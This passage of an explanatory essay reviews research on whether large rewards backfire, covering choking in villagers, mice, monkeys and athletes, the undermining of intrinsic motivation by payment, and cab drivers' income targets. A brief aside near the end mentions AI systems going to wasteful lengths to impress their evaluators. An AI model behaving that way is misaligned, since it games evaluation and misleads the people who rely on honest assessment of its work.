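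Packing Quarters, the puzzle among the Indian games, resembles an insight problem, and the highest-paid villagers did significantly worse at it. But they also did worse at Simon, which mostly requires concentrating on a single sequence of lights. In Nairobi, the huge bonus improved scores only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where people have to look past a tempting first answer. Neither experiment measured attention, so they provide little support for the idea that narrowed attention caused the worse performance.

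The broadest explanation is that performance depends on arousal, a general state of alertness and excitement. People do badly when half asleep and when frantic, so performance should peak somewhere in between, forming an upside-down U when graphed against arousal. Textbooks often name this curve after an article about mice, calling it the Yerkes-Dodson law.

In *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (1908), Yerkes and Dodson trained 40 mice to enter a white box instead of a black one. A mouse that started to enter the black box got an electric shock. Each mouse had ten trials a day until it made no mistakes for three days in a row, and the researchers counted how many trials it needed before its errors stopped. They varied the strength of the shock and how easy it was to tell the boxes apart.

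| Difference in brightness | Shock strengths tried | Mice at each strength | Strength with the fastest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great (easy) | 5 | 4 | 420 units, the strongest tried |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | About 300 units, the middle one |
| Slight (hard) | 4 | 2 | 195 units, just above the weakest |

On the easy task, learning got faster as the shock got stronger, apart from one small irregularity, so there was no upside-down U. The researchers stopped at 420 units to avoid injuring the animals. Strong shocks slowed learning only when the boxes were harder to distinguish, and the evidence for this came from 20 mice. With strong shocks, the mice chose just as quickly but less carefully.

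The article measures how the size of a penalty for mistakes, in this case a shock, affects how quickly mice learn. It doesn't mention arousal, and none of the mice perform a familiar skill for a reward. The shock is therefore closer to a training signal than to a bonus, although a mouse that had felt one shock could presumably dread the next.

According to Diamond and colleagues, the general curve came from psychologists in the 1950s, including Donald Hebb, who drew it without citing Yerkes and Dodson. From the 1960s, other authors attached Yerkes and Dodson's names to Hebb's curve and left out the easy task. Karl Halvor Teigen criticised such retellings in a 1994 article. In *En artikkel for alle arstider*, Teigen (2017) complains that as the 1994 article's citations passed 200, the proportion that described the law correctly kept falling.

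Other critics object to the law itself. *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U* (Hancock and Ganey, 2003) argues that the mouse experiments have little to do with human performance under stress and that the idea of a single state of arousal has failed. *From law to folklore* (Corbett, 2015) says that the law "has no basis in empirical fact" and that managers use it to justify keeping employees under stress. *From mice to music* (Rivera, Smyth and colleagues) found that research on musicians' performance anxiety assumes an optimal level of arousal on limited evidence.

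Corbett's criticism of the single curve is fair, but it is too harsh on the original finding. *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* lists later replications in cats, rats and people. In one, rats had to escape from under water. They learned an easy version of the task fastest under the most stressful conditions, but moderate stress worked best on a harder version.

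The single curve is hard to test as an explanation of choking because it can fit almost any result. If a bonus improves performance, the person must have been below the peak, and if it harms performance, the person must have gone past it. A real test would measure arousal separately and predict where the peak lies before anyone sees the scores. The version that accounts for task difficulty also requires rating difficulty in advance, which Diamond and colleagues concede is hard to do objectively.

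### Monkeys working for a jackpot

The clearest example of performance that rises and then falls as rewards grow comes from three rhesus monkeys. Smoulder, Pavlovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios*, trained them to move a cursor by reaching with one hand. At the start of each trial, a target appeared whose shape or colour showed how much liquid the monkey could earn. When a go signal came after a short delay, the monkey had to reach the target quickly and hold the cursor there for 0.4 seconds. The researchers made the target small enough and the time short enough that the monkeys often failed.

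The reward could be small, medium, large or, in 5% of trials, a jackpot ten times the medium size. When the monkeys could choose between two targets, they took the jackpot every time, which shows that they understood the signals.

| Change in success rate, in percentage points | Monkey N | Monkey F | Monkey E |
|---|---|---|---|
| From small to large reward | +8.0 | +8.1 | +24.5 |
| From large reward to jackpot | −25.2 | −9.6 | −17.2 |
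| Sessions in which the jackpot lowered success | 6 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 11 of 11 |

The fall was significant in every animal, but its size relative to the earlier rise varied. Monkey N did 17 points worse for the jackpot than for the small reward, and monkey F did about equally well for both. Monkey E still did 7 points better for the jackpot, although its "small" reward was nothing.

A jackpot is both large and rare, so either its size or its rarity could have caused the fall in success. The researchers tried to separate the two effects in monkey E. They first added a signal for a large reward that was as rare as the jackpot. Success fell by 4.1 points compared with the ordinary large reward (p = 0.075), against 14.3 points for the jackpot. In other sessions, they added a second jackpot signal that appeared as often as the ordinary rewards. Success fell by 4.5 points for this common jackpot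 (p = 0.16), against 14.8 points for the rare one.

Neither size nor rarity alone was enough to cause a large fall. Their separate effects add up to a drop of about nine points, less than the 14 or 15 observed. But the data come from one animal and have wide margins of error, so this is only weak evidence that a reward must be both unusually large and unusually rare to have this effect. Smoulder and colleagues also consider it possible that the monkey learned a bad habit in response to the original jackpot signal and kept it when the new one appeared, which would mean that choking is partly learned.

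The monkeys failed mainly because they were too cautious. As the reward grew, the first fast part of the reach covered less of the distance, and the monkeys took longer to home in on the target. They tended to overshoot for small rewards, but more often stopped short or ran out of time for jackpots. Smoulder and colleagues think this pattern fits explicit monitoring best. The monkeys could also have been sensibly trading speed for accuracy but gone too far under a strict time limit. However, monkey F also choked in a second task with plenty of time, where it had to keep the cursor on a marked path. Caution also doesn't explain every failure, since all three monkeys were more likely to start too early when a jackpot was at stake.

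The same laboratory looked for a cause in the brain and published its findings in the journal *Neuron* in 2024. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the researchers recorded hundreds of neurons in the motor cortex, which helps plan and control movement. They found that a pattern of activity before the monkey moved indicated whether it was about to fail.

If each neuron's firing rate is treated as a coordinate, the activity of all the neurons at one moment is a single point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Before a good reach, that point lies in a certain region. Larger promised rewards move it in a consistent direction, at first into that region. The jackpot moves it out the far side, where the preparations for reaches in different directions are harder to tell apart. The Medical Republic's *Why we choke under pressure* quotes the researchers describing this as "a collapse in neural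 information about the upcoming reach". According to Coleman (2024), they call their explanation the neural-bias hypothesis.

This is far more specific than an arousal curve because it identifies a measurable change that precedes the failure. But recordings alone cannot establish that the change causes the failure. In Live Science's *Monkey study reveals science behind 'choking under pressure'*, the sports psychologist Christopher Mesagno cautions that human choking can involve social anxiety, which monkeys may not have.

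Other monkeys react less uniformly. *Endogenous cortisol correlates with performance under pressure on a working memory task* describes 20 capuchins that had to remember a picture and then pick it out. On a quarter of the trials, a blue background signalled three rewards instead of one. The monkeys had learned to associate blue with harder trials, but the blue test trials were no harder than the rest. The review *Under pressure* notes that many of these monkeys did not choke overall, and some did better when more was at stake. These results do not contradict the jackpot experiment, because tripling a reward on a quarter of trials is a much milder change than offering a rare jackpot.

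### Evidence from sport

Professional sport offers larger rewards than laboratory experiments can, along with records of thousands of attempts at the same task. Smoulder and colleagues looked at American football field goals attempted from 40 to 55 yards between 2001 and 2019. Kickers succeeded 75% of the time in the regular season, but only 66% when less than two minutes remained and the kick would tie or win the game. Pressure may not explain the whole difference, since a team running out of time may have to kick from farther away or in worse conditions.

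Darts avoids many of these problems because players always throw from the same distance and opponents cannot interfere. Ötting, Deutscher and colleagues (2020), in *Performance under pressure in skill tasks*, analysed 32,274 throws from nearly a year of professional tournaments, where the best players regularly earn more than a million euros a year. They found no evidence that players did worse or better under pressure.

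*Incentives, Performance and Choking in Darts*, by Klein Teeselink, Potter van Loon and colleagues, covers 29,381 matches by amateurs and young players as well as professionals. The amateurs and young players got considerably worse at decisive moments, while the professionals seemed less susceptible. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that practice makes a skill easier to disrupt, as it did in the putting experiments, because professionals have practised the most.

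Selection could explain the difference. People who choke at decisive moments win fewer matches and are less likely to become professionals, so those who remain are the least likely to choke. In team sports, coaches select further by choosing who takes the important shots. Professionals have also had years to get used to pressure. And since their income depends on every tournament, the data compare high stakes with still higher ones. Finding that professionals don't choke is therefore weak evidence about how an ordinary person would react to a sudden fortune.

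Some professionals still choke under pressure. Ötting and colleagues cite a study of free throws in the National Basketball Association, in which players did much worse when their team was one or two points behind or one point ahead. They did better when the score was tied and a miss would lead to overtime instead of defeat. The evidence from soccer penalties is mixed. In one study, success fell as the kick became more important, but in another, it rose with pressure in German cup shootouts. Penalties are also harder to interpret than darts because a goalkeeper can cause a miss.

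### Why the reward has to be anticipated

All of these explanations depend on what performers expect while they are acting. The monkeys saw the jackpot signal before they moved, and their brain activity changed during preparation, before they received any liquid. Changing how people think about a payment can also change its effect, even when the amount stays the same. Dunne, Chib and colleagues (2018), in *Reappraisal of incentives ameliorates choking under pressure*, asked participants in a demanding movement task to think of a possible prize as money they would lose if they failed. Choking fell significantly, and so did the response to prize size in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain involved in processing rewards. The two-month delay at Middlebury also seemed to reduce choking without changing the size of the prize.

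Expecting a reward harms performance only if it can interfere with something the task needs. Working memory is small, so worry uses it up. Self-consciousness disrupts a golf swing because skilled golfers normally swing without thinking about their movements. In the monkeys' motor system, a signal about reward could interfere with the plan for a movement.

A training update happens after the system has attempted the task, so it can't disrupt that attempt in any of these ways. A trained system could choke only if it represented the reward in advance, perhaps because of a prompt, and that representation interfered with its work.

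## When payment displaces other motives

People who choke under pressure still want to do well, but payment could also harm performance by weakening that desire. Many people solve puzzles, draw pictures or collect money for charity without any reward, and they might try less hard once someone pays them. Psychologists call the willingness to do a task for its own sake intrinsic motivation. If an offer of payment reduces it, or reduces another motive such as duty, economists call the effect crowding out.

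### Interest after the reward stops

Edward Deci started this line of research with three experiments published in 1971, which Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico describe in *Beyond Reinforcement*. In the first, 24 students came in on three days to work on Soma puzzles, which involve fitting blocks together to match a picture. Partway through a session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could keep working on the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever they liked, while a hidden observer timed how long they spent puzzling. In the second session, one group earned $1 for every puzzle they solved. In the third session, the experimenter told them that the money had run out.

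The students who had earned money spent much less of the last break on the puzzles than of the first. The time fell less in the group that never heard about payment. With so few people, the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

Deci's second experiment took place at a student newspaper, where one team of four headline writers earned 50 cents per headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the team that had been paid hardly improved. With only two teams, almost any other difference between them could explain this result. In the third experiment, Deci praised students for their puzzle-solving instead of paying them. Their interest held steady, while students who heard no praise lost interest.

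In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran a similar experiment with nursery school children. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, they chose the half of the children who had shown the most spontaneous interest in a new drawing activity. They promised some of these children a "good player award" for drawing. In free play some days later, the children promised the award spent about half as much time drawing as children who had received no award. A surprise award did not reduce drawing time.

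All these experiments measured what people did after the reward ended, though the newspaper experiment also recorded speed during the paid weeks. Deci did not dispute that a reward can make people work harder while it lasts. Psychologists call the later loss of interest undermining, and an example would be someone who does excellent work all week for a bonus and then ignores the task at the weekend. The Indian villagers, by contrast, did worse while the money was still on offer. Neither finding implies the other, though people often cite them together as evidence that rewards backfire.

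Fatigue or disappointment could also explain the loss of interest. People who worked harder for pay may be tired of the task, or the end of the payments may make a puzzle they once enjoyed feel like a bad deal. Kou Murayama and colleagues scanned the brains of people in Japan as they played an enjoyable stopwatch game. They promised half the players money for success and gave the others a comparable sum as a surprise. The first group played less in their free time. When both groups later played with no money on offer, the first group also showed less activity in brain areas that process rewards. Either lost interest or disappointment could produce this pattern, so the scans do not show which one occurred.

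Psychologists who believe that rewards can reduce interest have explained the effect in two main ways. Lepper and his colleagues thought that people work out their own motives much as an onlooker would. A child who draws for an award concludes that the award must be the reason, and so has less reason to draw without one. This overjustification hypothesis suggests that a larger reward should do more harm because it is a more convincing reason. Deci and Richard Ryan's cognitive evaluation theory puts more weight on how a reward feels. A reward can lower people's interest if it feels like an attempt to control them, or raise it if it feels like evidence that they are good at the task. The theory can therefore explain why money and praise have different effects.

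### Why the meta-analyses disagreed

By the 1990s there were about a hundred such experiments, and psychologists disagreed about how to interpret them. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the results and concluded that, overall, rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation. They wrote that "teachers have no reason to resist implementing incentive systems". When critics attacked their methods, they defended them as "appropriate, robust, and statistically correct".

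Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan then pooled 128 experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) and found that most rewards people expected did substantial harm. Lehtivuori followed the same steps with 142 laboratory experiments in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (2023). The table shows both sets of effects on how much people chose to do the task afterwards, measured as differences from an unrewarded group in standard deviations.

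| What the reward was for | Deci, Koestner and Ryan | Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| Doing the task well | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.33 |

On a bell curve, −0.40 is a fall from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. Lehtivuori found no significant effect of rewards that were unexpected or that people received whether or not they did the task. Many of the same experiments presumably went into both columns, which makes their similarity less reassuring.

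In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) attribute their disagreement with Cameron and Pierce to differences in method, since both teams reviewed much the same literature. By their account, Cameron and Pierce averaged boring tasks together with interesting ones, while Deci's team left the boring ones out. Cameron and Pierce also counted some measurements taken while the reward was still on offer, when people have an obvious reason to continue, and sometimes compared rewarded people with an unsuitable control group. They discarded about 20% of the effects as outliers, compared with about 4% in the newer analysis.

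Intrinsic motivation means wanting to do something for its own sake, so it is a mistake to measure it while a reward is still on offer. Whether to include boring tasks depends more on the question. A test of whether rewards destroy interest should leave them out, because nobody can lose an interest they never had. But a teacher deciding whether to reward children for practising their times tables needs to know about dull tasks too. Averaging the results for both kinds of task answers neither question. If half the experiments found an effect of −0.4 on interesting tasks and the other half found +0.4 on dull ones, the average would be zero even though every experiment found an effect.

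In their next meta-analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001), Cameron and her colleagues separated interesting tasks from low-interest ones. They still concluded that rewards are not harmful in general, and found that rewards for low-interest tasks led people to choose to do them more later. On interesting tasks, they too found harm from tangible rewards that people expected and that depended only loosely on how well they did. The two camps now disagreed less than their titles suggest. They still differed over payment for doing an interesting task well, which Cameron and her colleagues found harmless or even helpful, whereas the table above shows a moderate loss.

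The harm also looks much smaller when researchers ask people how interesting they find the task. The 1999 meta-analysis found effects of −0.15 when people were rewarded for working on a task and −0.17 when they were rewarded for finishing it. Lehtivuori found a significant fall in reported interest only when people were rewarded for working on the task (−0.16), and a small rise when they were rewarded for doing well (0.11). If payment made a task less enjoyable, one would expect people to notice. They may be poor judges of their own interest, or some may leave the puzzles alone in the break for other reasons, such as feeling that they have already done their share.

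It is also unclear how far this applies to jobs. Nearly all the experiments used simple tasks like puzzles and drawing. Lehtivuori also pooled 42 samples of people at work and found practically no correlation (0.05, not significant) between performance pay and intrinsic motivation. In workplaces where employees experienced the pay as controlling, the correlation was −0.10. These correlations don't establish causation, since firms may introduce bonuses because their employees are bored.

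The best-known synthesis of research on performance itself, by Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford in 2014, pooled 183 studies with more than 200,000 participants. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not there was an incentive, though the link was weaker where the incentive depended directly on performance. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of performance better than incentives did, while incentives were better at predicting quantity. These findings too are mostly correlations, but they fit badly with the idea that an incentive simply replaces interest.

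Bardach and Murayama, in *The role of rewards in motivation*, argue that the two camps have been studying different stages of the same process. A reward can get a bored student to start on a subject. Learning a little about it then raises new questions, and answering those is rewarding in itself. Once that cycle is running, an outside reward may interrupt it. This explanation reconciles the findings sensibly, but it comes from a narrative review and still needs direct tests. They also cite work by Goswami and Urminsky, who added up engagement during and after a temporary reward and found a strongly positive net effect, meaning that the increase during the reward outweighed any later decline.

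### Small payments compared with none

The studies pooled so far mostly compare a reward with no reward, so they provide little evidence about the effect of reward size. Gneezy and Rustichini varied the size and measured performance while the pay was on offer in *Pay Enough* (1998), published in 2000 as *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a test for university applicants, choosing questions that depended mostly on effort. Everyone received 60 shekels, about $17, for coming. One group heard nothing about further pay. The others earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer, so a perfect score at the lowest rate would have added only 5 shekels.

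| | No further pay | 0.1 shekel | 1 shekel | 3 shekels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers | 28.4 | 23.1 | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| People with fewer than 16 correct | 6 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Average among everyone else | 33.1 | 30.7 | 34.7 | 34.1 |

Students on the 0.1 shekel rate did worse than those with no rate, while those on the 1 and 3 shekel rates did best. Tripling the rate from 1 shekel to 3 made no difference. The evidence is much stronger for the gap between 0.1 and 1 shekel (p = 0.0004) than for the gaps between no rate and 0.1 shekel (p = 0.09) or no rate and 1 shekel (p = 0.07).

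About two-thirds of the harm from the tiny rate came from students who barely tried. Eight of the 40 students on that rate got no answers right, compared with four of those who were offered no rate. Among students with at least 16 correct answers, the remaining gap between the groups was small and not significant (p = 0.26). Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that students mostly decided whether to try at all, and that an adequate rate got all of them to try.

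Differences between individuals were also large compared with the effects of pay. A reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News compares the students in the middle of each group and finds a gap of up to 13 answers between pay rates. The gap between the lower and upper quartiles within the 1-shekel group was just as large. With only 40 students per group, a chance difference in ability between the groups could explain part of the fall.

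The second was a field experiment on Israel's "donation days", when high school students go door to door in pairs collecting for charity. Gneezy and Rustichini told 90 pairs about the importance of the cause and said that the results would be public. They also offered some pairs 1% of what they collected and others 10%. Pairs without a commission collected 239 shekels on average, those offered 1% collected 154, and those offered 10% collected 219. Nine of the 30 pairs offered 1% collected nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs.

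Again the harm from the small payment was only marginally significant (p = 0.10), and even the larger commission did no better than none. The p-values also treat the pairs as independent, although each offer went to two groups of 15 pairs, and one group may have worked in a poorer neighbourhood. Ignoring this problem and combining the two experiments' p-values for small pay against no pay gives about 0.02. That is reasonable evidence of a real effect, but it hardly establishes the firm law that the paper's title suggests.

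What it would mean for the size of a reward is easier to see in symbols. Suppose that people put in effort *v* when nobody mentions money. An offer of *r* reduces this by a fixed amount *d*, because the task now looks like paid work, and adds *g*(*r*), which grows with the rate:

effort = *v* − *d* + *g*(*r*)

Payment does harm if *g*(*r*) is smaller than *d*. In Haifa, the break-even point was between 0.1 and 1 shekel per answer. On this account, introducing payment does the damage, and a bigger payment offsets it. In choking, by contrast, the bigger payment does the damage. Haifa, unlike rural India, is therefore not evidence that high rewards backfire, because the harm there came from small payments.

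In 2018, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published a much larger test of very low pay, in which nearly 10,000 online workers earned a flat fee for pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes. Workers who got no additional pay scored 1,521 points on average. Those who also earned a cent for every 1,000 points, or about two cents in all, averaged 1,883. A cent for every 100 points produced an average of 2,029, and ten cents produced 2,175. Even the two-cent payment raised output by 24%, and multiplying the rate by a hundred added another 16%.

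With more than 500 people in each of these groups, chance cannot explain the difference from Haifa, but the nature of the work might. Hardly anyone enjoys pressing keys, and online workers already think of the work as a job, so the payment had little other motivation to displace. People have more reason to try on an intelligence test, where their pride is involved, or when collecting for charity, which is a good deed. The experiment shows that tiny payments do not generally backfire, but it does not rule out harm where people have stronger reasons than money to try.

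### Crowding out behind a large payment

In the equation above, high pay hides the loss of motivation without preventing it. One way to check for that loss is to remove the payment and see how hard people then work. Huffman and Bognanno (2018), in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*, did this with 39 people whom a marketing agency had hired for an afternoon at an American street festival to persuade passers-by to register for a phone payment service by text message. All of them earned $18 an hour. For one hour, 20 of them also earned $5 per registration.

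While the bonus lasted, these 20 workers signed up more people than the others did. After it ended, their output gradually fell below that of the workers who had never had a bonus. In a survey afterwards, Huffman and Bognanno found little evidence that tiredness had caused the decline. A minority of the workers said the bonus had made them more motivated, but more reported losing motivation.

This is unusual evidence that crowding out can happen among people doing a real job, even when the pay rate is high enough to raise output, but the experiment was small. The two groups worked at different ends of the street to keep them from exchanging information, so a change in the crowd at one end could have affected the result. The workers had also learned an hour earlier that a registration could be worth $5. They may have resented doing the same work without the extra pay, even if they liked the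 work as much as before.

### What an offer of pay can reveal

Economists have a different explanation for these effects that doesn't assume people misread their own motives. In 2003 Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole pointed out that whoever offers a reward often knows more about the task than the person doing it. If parents promise a child ten dollars for trying a new vegetable, the child may reasonably suspect that it tastes awful.

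Their argument works roughly as follows. A worker does a task if

*b* + *v* ≥ *E*(*c* | *b*)

where *b* is the bonus, *v* is whatever else the worker gets out of the task, and *E*(*c* | *b*) is the worker's best guess at how unpleasant the task will be, given the bonus. Employers need to offer more for unpleasant tasks, so a higher bonus raises the guess. If the bonus goes up by $10 and the guess by only $6, the worker is still $4 more willing than before. But when the employer withdraws the bonus, the worker keeps the gloomier view of the task and is now $6 less willing than at the start. The bonus helped while it lasted and did harm afterwards, which is the pattern Deci looked for.

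The same reasoning applies to trust. A manager who believes that an employee would do good work anyway has no need to offer a bonus. The employee can therefore read the offer as a sign that the manager doubts their commitment or ability.

This signalling account explains why surprise rewards do no harm, since an unexpected reward cannot have been an inducement. The tiny payments in Haifa, which lowered performance at once, are harder to explain this way, because a well-informed employer would never offer a bonus that costs money and reduces output. But Gneezy and Rustichini found that people do make this mistake. They offered 53 other students 1 shekel for each correct answer by a test-taker, and asked them to choose between giving the test-taker 0.1 shekel of it and paying nothing. Forty-six chose to pay. Going by the averages in the experiment, they could expect about 21 shekels, compared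 with 28 if they paid nothing.

Signalling is also unlikely to explain the behaviour of very young children. Ryan and colleagues describe an experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello with toddlers of about 20 months, who eagerly picked up things that an adult had dropped. Toddlers who received a toy for helping later helped less often than those who received praise or no response. They are unlikely to have reasoned about what the adult knew. Researchers could test the signalling account in adults by telling them that a coin toss had decided who would get the offer. Participants could then infer nothing about the task from the offer, so any remaining harm would have another cause.

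*Performance Incentives in Education* (2025), a field experiment, paid university students for reaching particular course grades. Performance fell, which the paper attributes to goals that did not match the students' abilities. Low-ability students with high goals suffered most, and letting students choose their own goals partly solved the problem. The fall could easily be mistaken for crowding out, although it came from poorly matched goals.

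In the basic training update, a reward conveys no information of this kind, because the policy doesn't infer why an engineer chose the number. A large task reward can swamp the small exploration bonus that some engineers add for trying unfamiliar things, but this happens because the two are added together and the task reward is much larger. Machine-learning researchers use the word "overjustification" for a different problem, in which a system goes to wasteful lengths to impress its evaluators. A language model that reads an offer of payment in a prompt is a closer parallel to the child with the vegetable, since it could in principle draw conclusions from the offer.

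### Attempts to repeat the findings

Other researchers have repeated some of the work on crowding out with large samples. In 2004, James Heyman and Dan Ariely asked participants how willing other people would be to help in return for cash or for goods such as sweets. Participants expected more cash to increase willingness, but they did not expect more expensive goods to do so. Heyman and Ariely took this to mean that money leads people to treat the exchange as commercial, while a gift keeps it social.

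In 2022, Imada and colleagues ran a preregistered replication of this study online with 3,302 people. They confirmed that the amount matters more for cash than for goods, but found that more generous goods also helped, so the two kinds of payment differ less sharply than the original suggested. FORRT's *Effort for Payment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Because participants predicted what others would do rather than doing any work themselves, even a perfect replication would be weak evidence about performance.

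In 2017, Matthew Chao reported that offering donors a thank-you gift, such as a mug or a tote bag, made them less likely to give. He found this both in a mailing for a real charity and in an online experiment. In the online experiment, the gift reduced giving only when it was visually prominent, which led Chao to suggest that it drew people's attention away from their reasons for giving. If he is right, a reward can crowd out other motives by distracting people from them, without changing what they care about.

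FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* records that Holzmeister and colleagues repeated the online experiment in 2024 and got the same result. Their sample was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds the size of the original. This is among the better evidence that offering people something extra can discourage them while the offer still stands. But it concerns a decision to donate, and neither repetition tested whether payment reduces people's later interest in a puzzle or makes them worse at solving one.

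## When higher pay reduces hours or shifts effort to what is measured

Higher pay can also reduce output from people who are neither nervous nor bored. Someone who aims to earn a fixed sum each day reaches it sooner when pay is higher, and may then stop work for the day. Someone paid for only one part of a job may put more effort into that part and neglect the rest.

### Cab drivers and daily income targets

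Suppose a cab driver stops work after earning $240. This takes 12 hours at $20 an hour and eight hours at $30 an hour. Hours equal *T*/*W*, where *T* is the earnings target and *W* is the hourly wage, so a 1% wage increase reduces hours by about 1%. The driver's elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage change in hours for each 1% change in the wage, is −1.

The habit costs the driver money. Over one bad day and one good day, the driver earns $480 for 20 hours of work, but working eight hours on the bad day and 12 on the good one would earn $520 for the same time. Standard economic theory therefore predicts that people will work more when pay is temporarily high. The theory allows that a permanent raise may reduce hours, because someone who is permanently richer may prefer more free time.

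Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cab Drivers*, concluded that drivers work to a daily earnings target. The drivers suited the question because most leased a cab for a 12-hour shift, kept the fares and stopped when they liked. The researchers had three sets of paper records, the largest covering 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers. A simple comparison gave elasticities of hours with respect to hourly earnings between about −0.6 and −0.2. When they used other drivers' earnings on the same day to predict each driver's own, the two larger sets gave elasticities between −1.3 and −0.9, about what a fixed target implies. The smallest set, with only 13 drivers, showed no clear effect.

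They used other drivers' earnings to avoid a problem called division bias. Hourly earnings are a day's income divided by its hours, so if a record shows a ten-hour shift as 11 hours, the shift looks too long and the hourly pay too low. Enough mistakes like this will make low pay seem to go with long hours even if pay has no effect. Other drivers' earnings don't contain one driver's recording errors, but using them doesn't remove the effects of conditions that all drivers share. On a day when driving is unpleasant, for example, cabs may be scarce, fares easy to find and shifts short.

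Farber's *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014) repeated the analysis with electronic records of about five million shifts by 8,802 New York drivers. Using other drivers' earnings in much the same way, he found an elasticity of +0.59. The elasticity was higher on night shifts (0.63) than on day shifts (0.37), probably because many day drivers have to hand over the cab at a set time.

His title refers to a popular claim based on the target theory, that cabs are scarce in the rain because drivers reach their earnings targets early and go home. About 7% fewer cabs were on the streets in rainy hours, but drivers earned no more per hour than in dry weather, so they could not have been reaching their targets early. The remaining cabs had passengers more of the time, but slower traffic offset this.

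In a more refined version of the theory, the target is what the driver expected to earn. A driver who expects a busy Friday sets a higher target for that day, so only surprises can produce the perverse effect. Farber found that only about an eighth of the variation in hourly earnings was a surprise. The theory also predicts targeting only when pay is fairly close to what the driver expected, because on a terrible day the target is out of reach and on a wonderful day it is worth working past the target.

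Farber calculated that if drivers mind a loss 1.5 times as much as they like an equal gain, about 98% of days fell within the range where targeting should appear. His limits seem wrong, because they match an underlying elasticity of 2 rather than the 0.5 he states. With 0.5, his formulas give a range from about 6% below expected pay to 8% above it, which still covers roughly nine days in ten. Targeting should therefore have been easy to see, but even on the half of days with the smallest surprises, the elasticity was +0.38.

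### What remains of the target theory

Some evidence still suggests that workers have some form of earnings target. In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, Thakral and Tô (2021) studied New York cab fares from 2013. Drivers who had just finished a trip after 8.5 hours of work were about 3% more likely to stop for the day if they had earned 10% more. If all the extra money had come in the last hour, they were 10% more likely to stop, while extra money from the first four hours made little or no difference. Thakral and Tô explain this with a target that adjusts to unexpected earnings during the day, by about 40% of the surprise within an hour and 90% within four.

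Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, offer a simpler reason why drivers go home after a lucrative trip. Many such trips are long and end in outer boroughs, where new passengers are hard to find. The paper also notes that drivers take more breaks as a shift goes on, which lowers average hourly earnings on long shifts and makes low pay appear to cause long hours. Its model reproduces both patterns without targets. Drivers in the model simply weigh what they can expect to earn next against what their time is worth to them. The New York data can therefore be explained without targets, though drivers may still have them. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* finds evidence of targeting in Singapore, using the somewhat random income losses that drivers suffer when passengers cancel or fail to appear.

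Drivers may also aim for a certain number of hours. *Understanding working time and relocation choices of ridehailing drivers* (2024) found that drivers with a working-time target became more likely to stop once they reached it, while the effects of earnings targets were not significant. A driver with a strict time target would not change their hours in response to pay.

Experiments avoid many of these problems because the researchers decide who gets more money. Andersen, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labour Supply*, ran two experiments in an Indian market where a typical vendor earned about 10 rupees an hour. In one, they offered randomly chosen vendors an extra 10, 30 or 60 rupees for each hour at work. Hours didn't measurably change on the first day, but on the second, vendors stayed about ten minutes longer for every extra 10 rupees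 an hour. In the other, a Western customer paid some vendors 500 rupees for a pack of betel nuts that normally cost 17. That morning sale brought in about a week's income, so a vendor with a daily income target would be expected to stop early. These vendors left no earlier than others and haggled just as hard.

That result is also relevant to whether the villagers in Ariely and colleagues' Indian experiment eased off because they already felt rich. The market vendors' windfall had no visible effect on their effort, though it was smaller relative to their income than the top prizes in the Indian experiment.

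The most direct recent test is *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers* (Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam, 2026), an experiment in Stockholm with 109 sellers, most of whom lacked permanent housing. The researchers tossed a coin for each seller to decide who would get a bonus of 10 kronor a copy for one issue, on top of the usual 40. Sellers with the bonus sold about 21% more copies than the others, after adjustment for earlier sales, whereas a seller aiming for a fixed monthly income would have sold 20% fewer.

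The estimate is fragile, however. Without the top seller, the gain halves to about 12 copies and is no longer statistically significant. The control group also knew they would get the bonus with the next issue, so some may have saved their energy for it. But a large fall in sales looks unlikely. When Ekman and colleagues applied the cab-driver method to the sellers' earlier records, they got a strongly negative elasticity, much of which they attribute to division bias. Someone relying on those records alone might have concluded that the sellers stopped work once they reached an income target.

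People must also notice a change in pay before they can respond to it. In *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, Adamo and Cantarella (2026) compared the behaviour of 1,632 British online workers in an experiment and in their ordinary work. In the experiment, which displayed the pay throughout, falling short of expected pay had about twice the effect of exceeding it. In an ordinary week, shortfalls had no stronger effect than gains, and workers who didn't keep track of their earnings responded much less to unexpected changes. Reference points may therefore matter more in experiments than in most jobs.

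A fixed daily target describes most of these workers poorly, and they usually work more when pay rises temporarily. It is still unclear whether recent windfalls make some drivers stop early for psychological reasons. Even if they do, this reduces how much the drivers work rather than how well they work. Little of this effect could appear in an experiment that gives everyone four minutes to add numbers.

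### Paying for one part of a job

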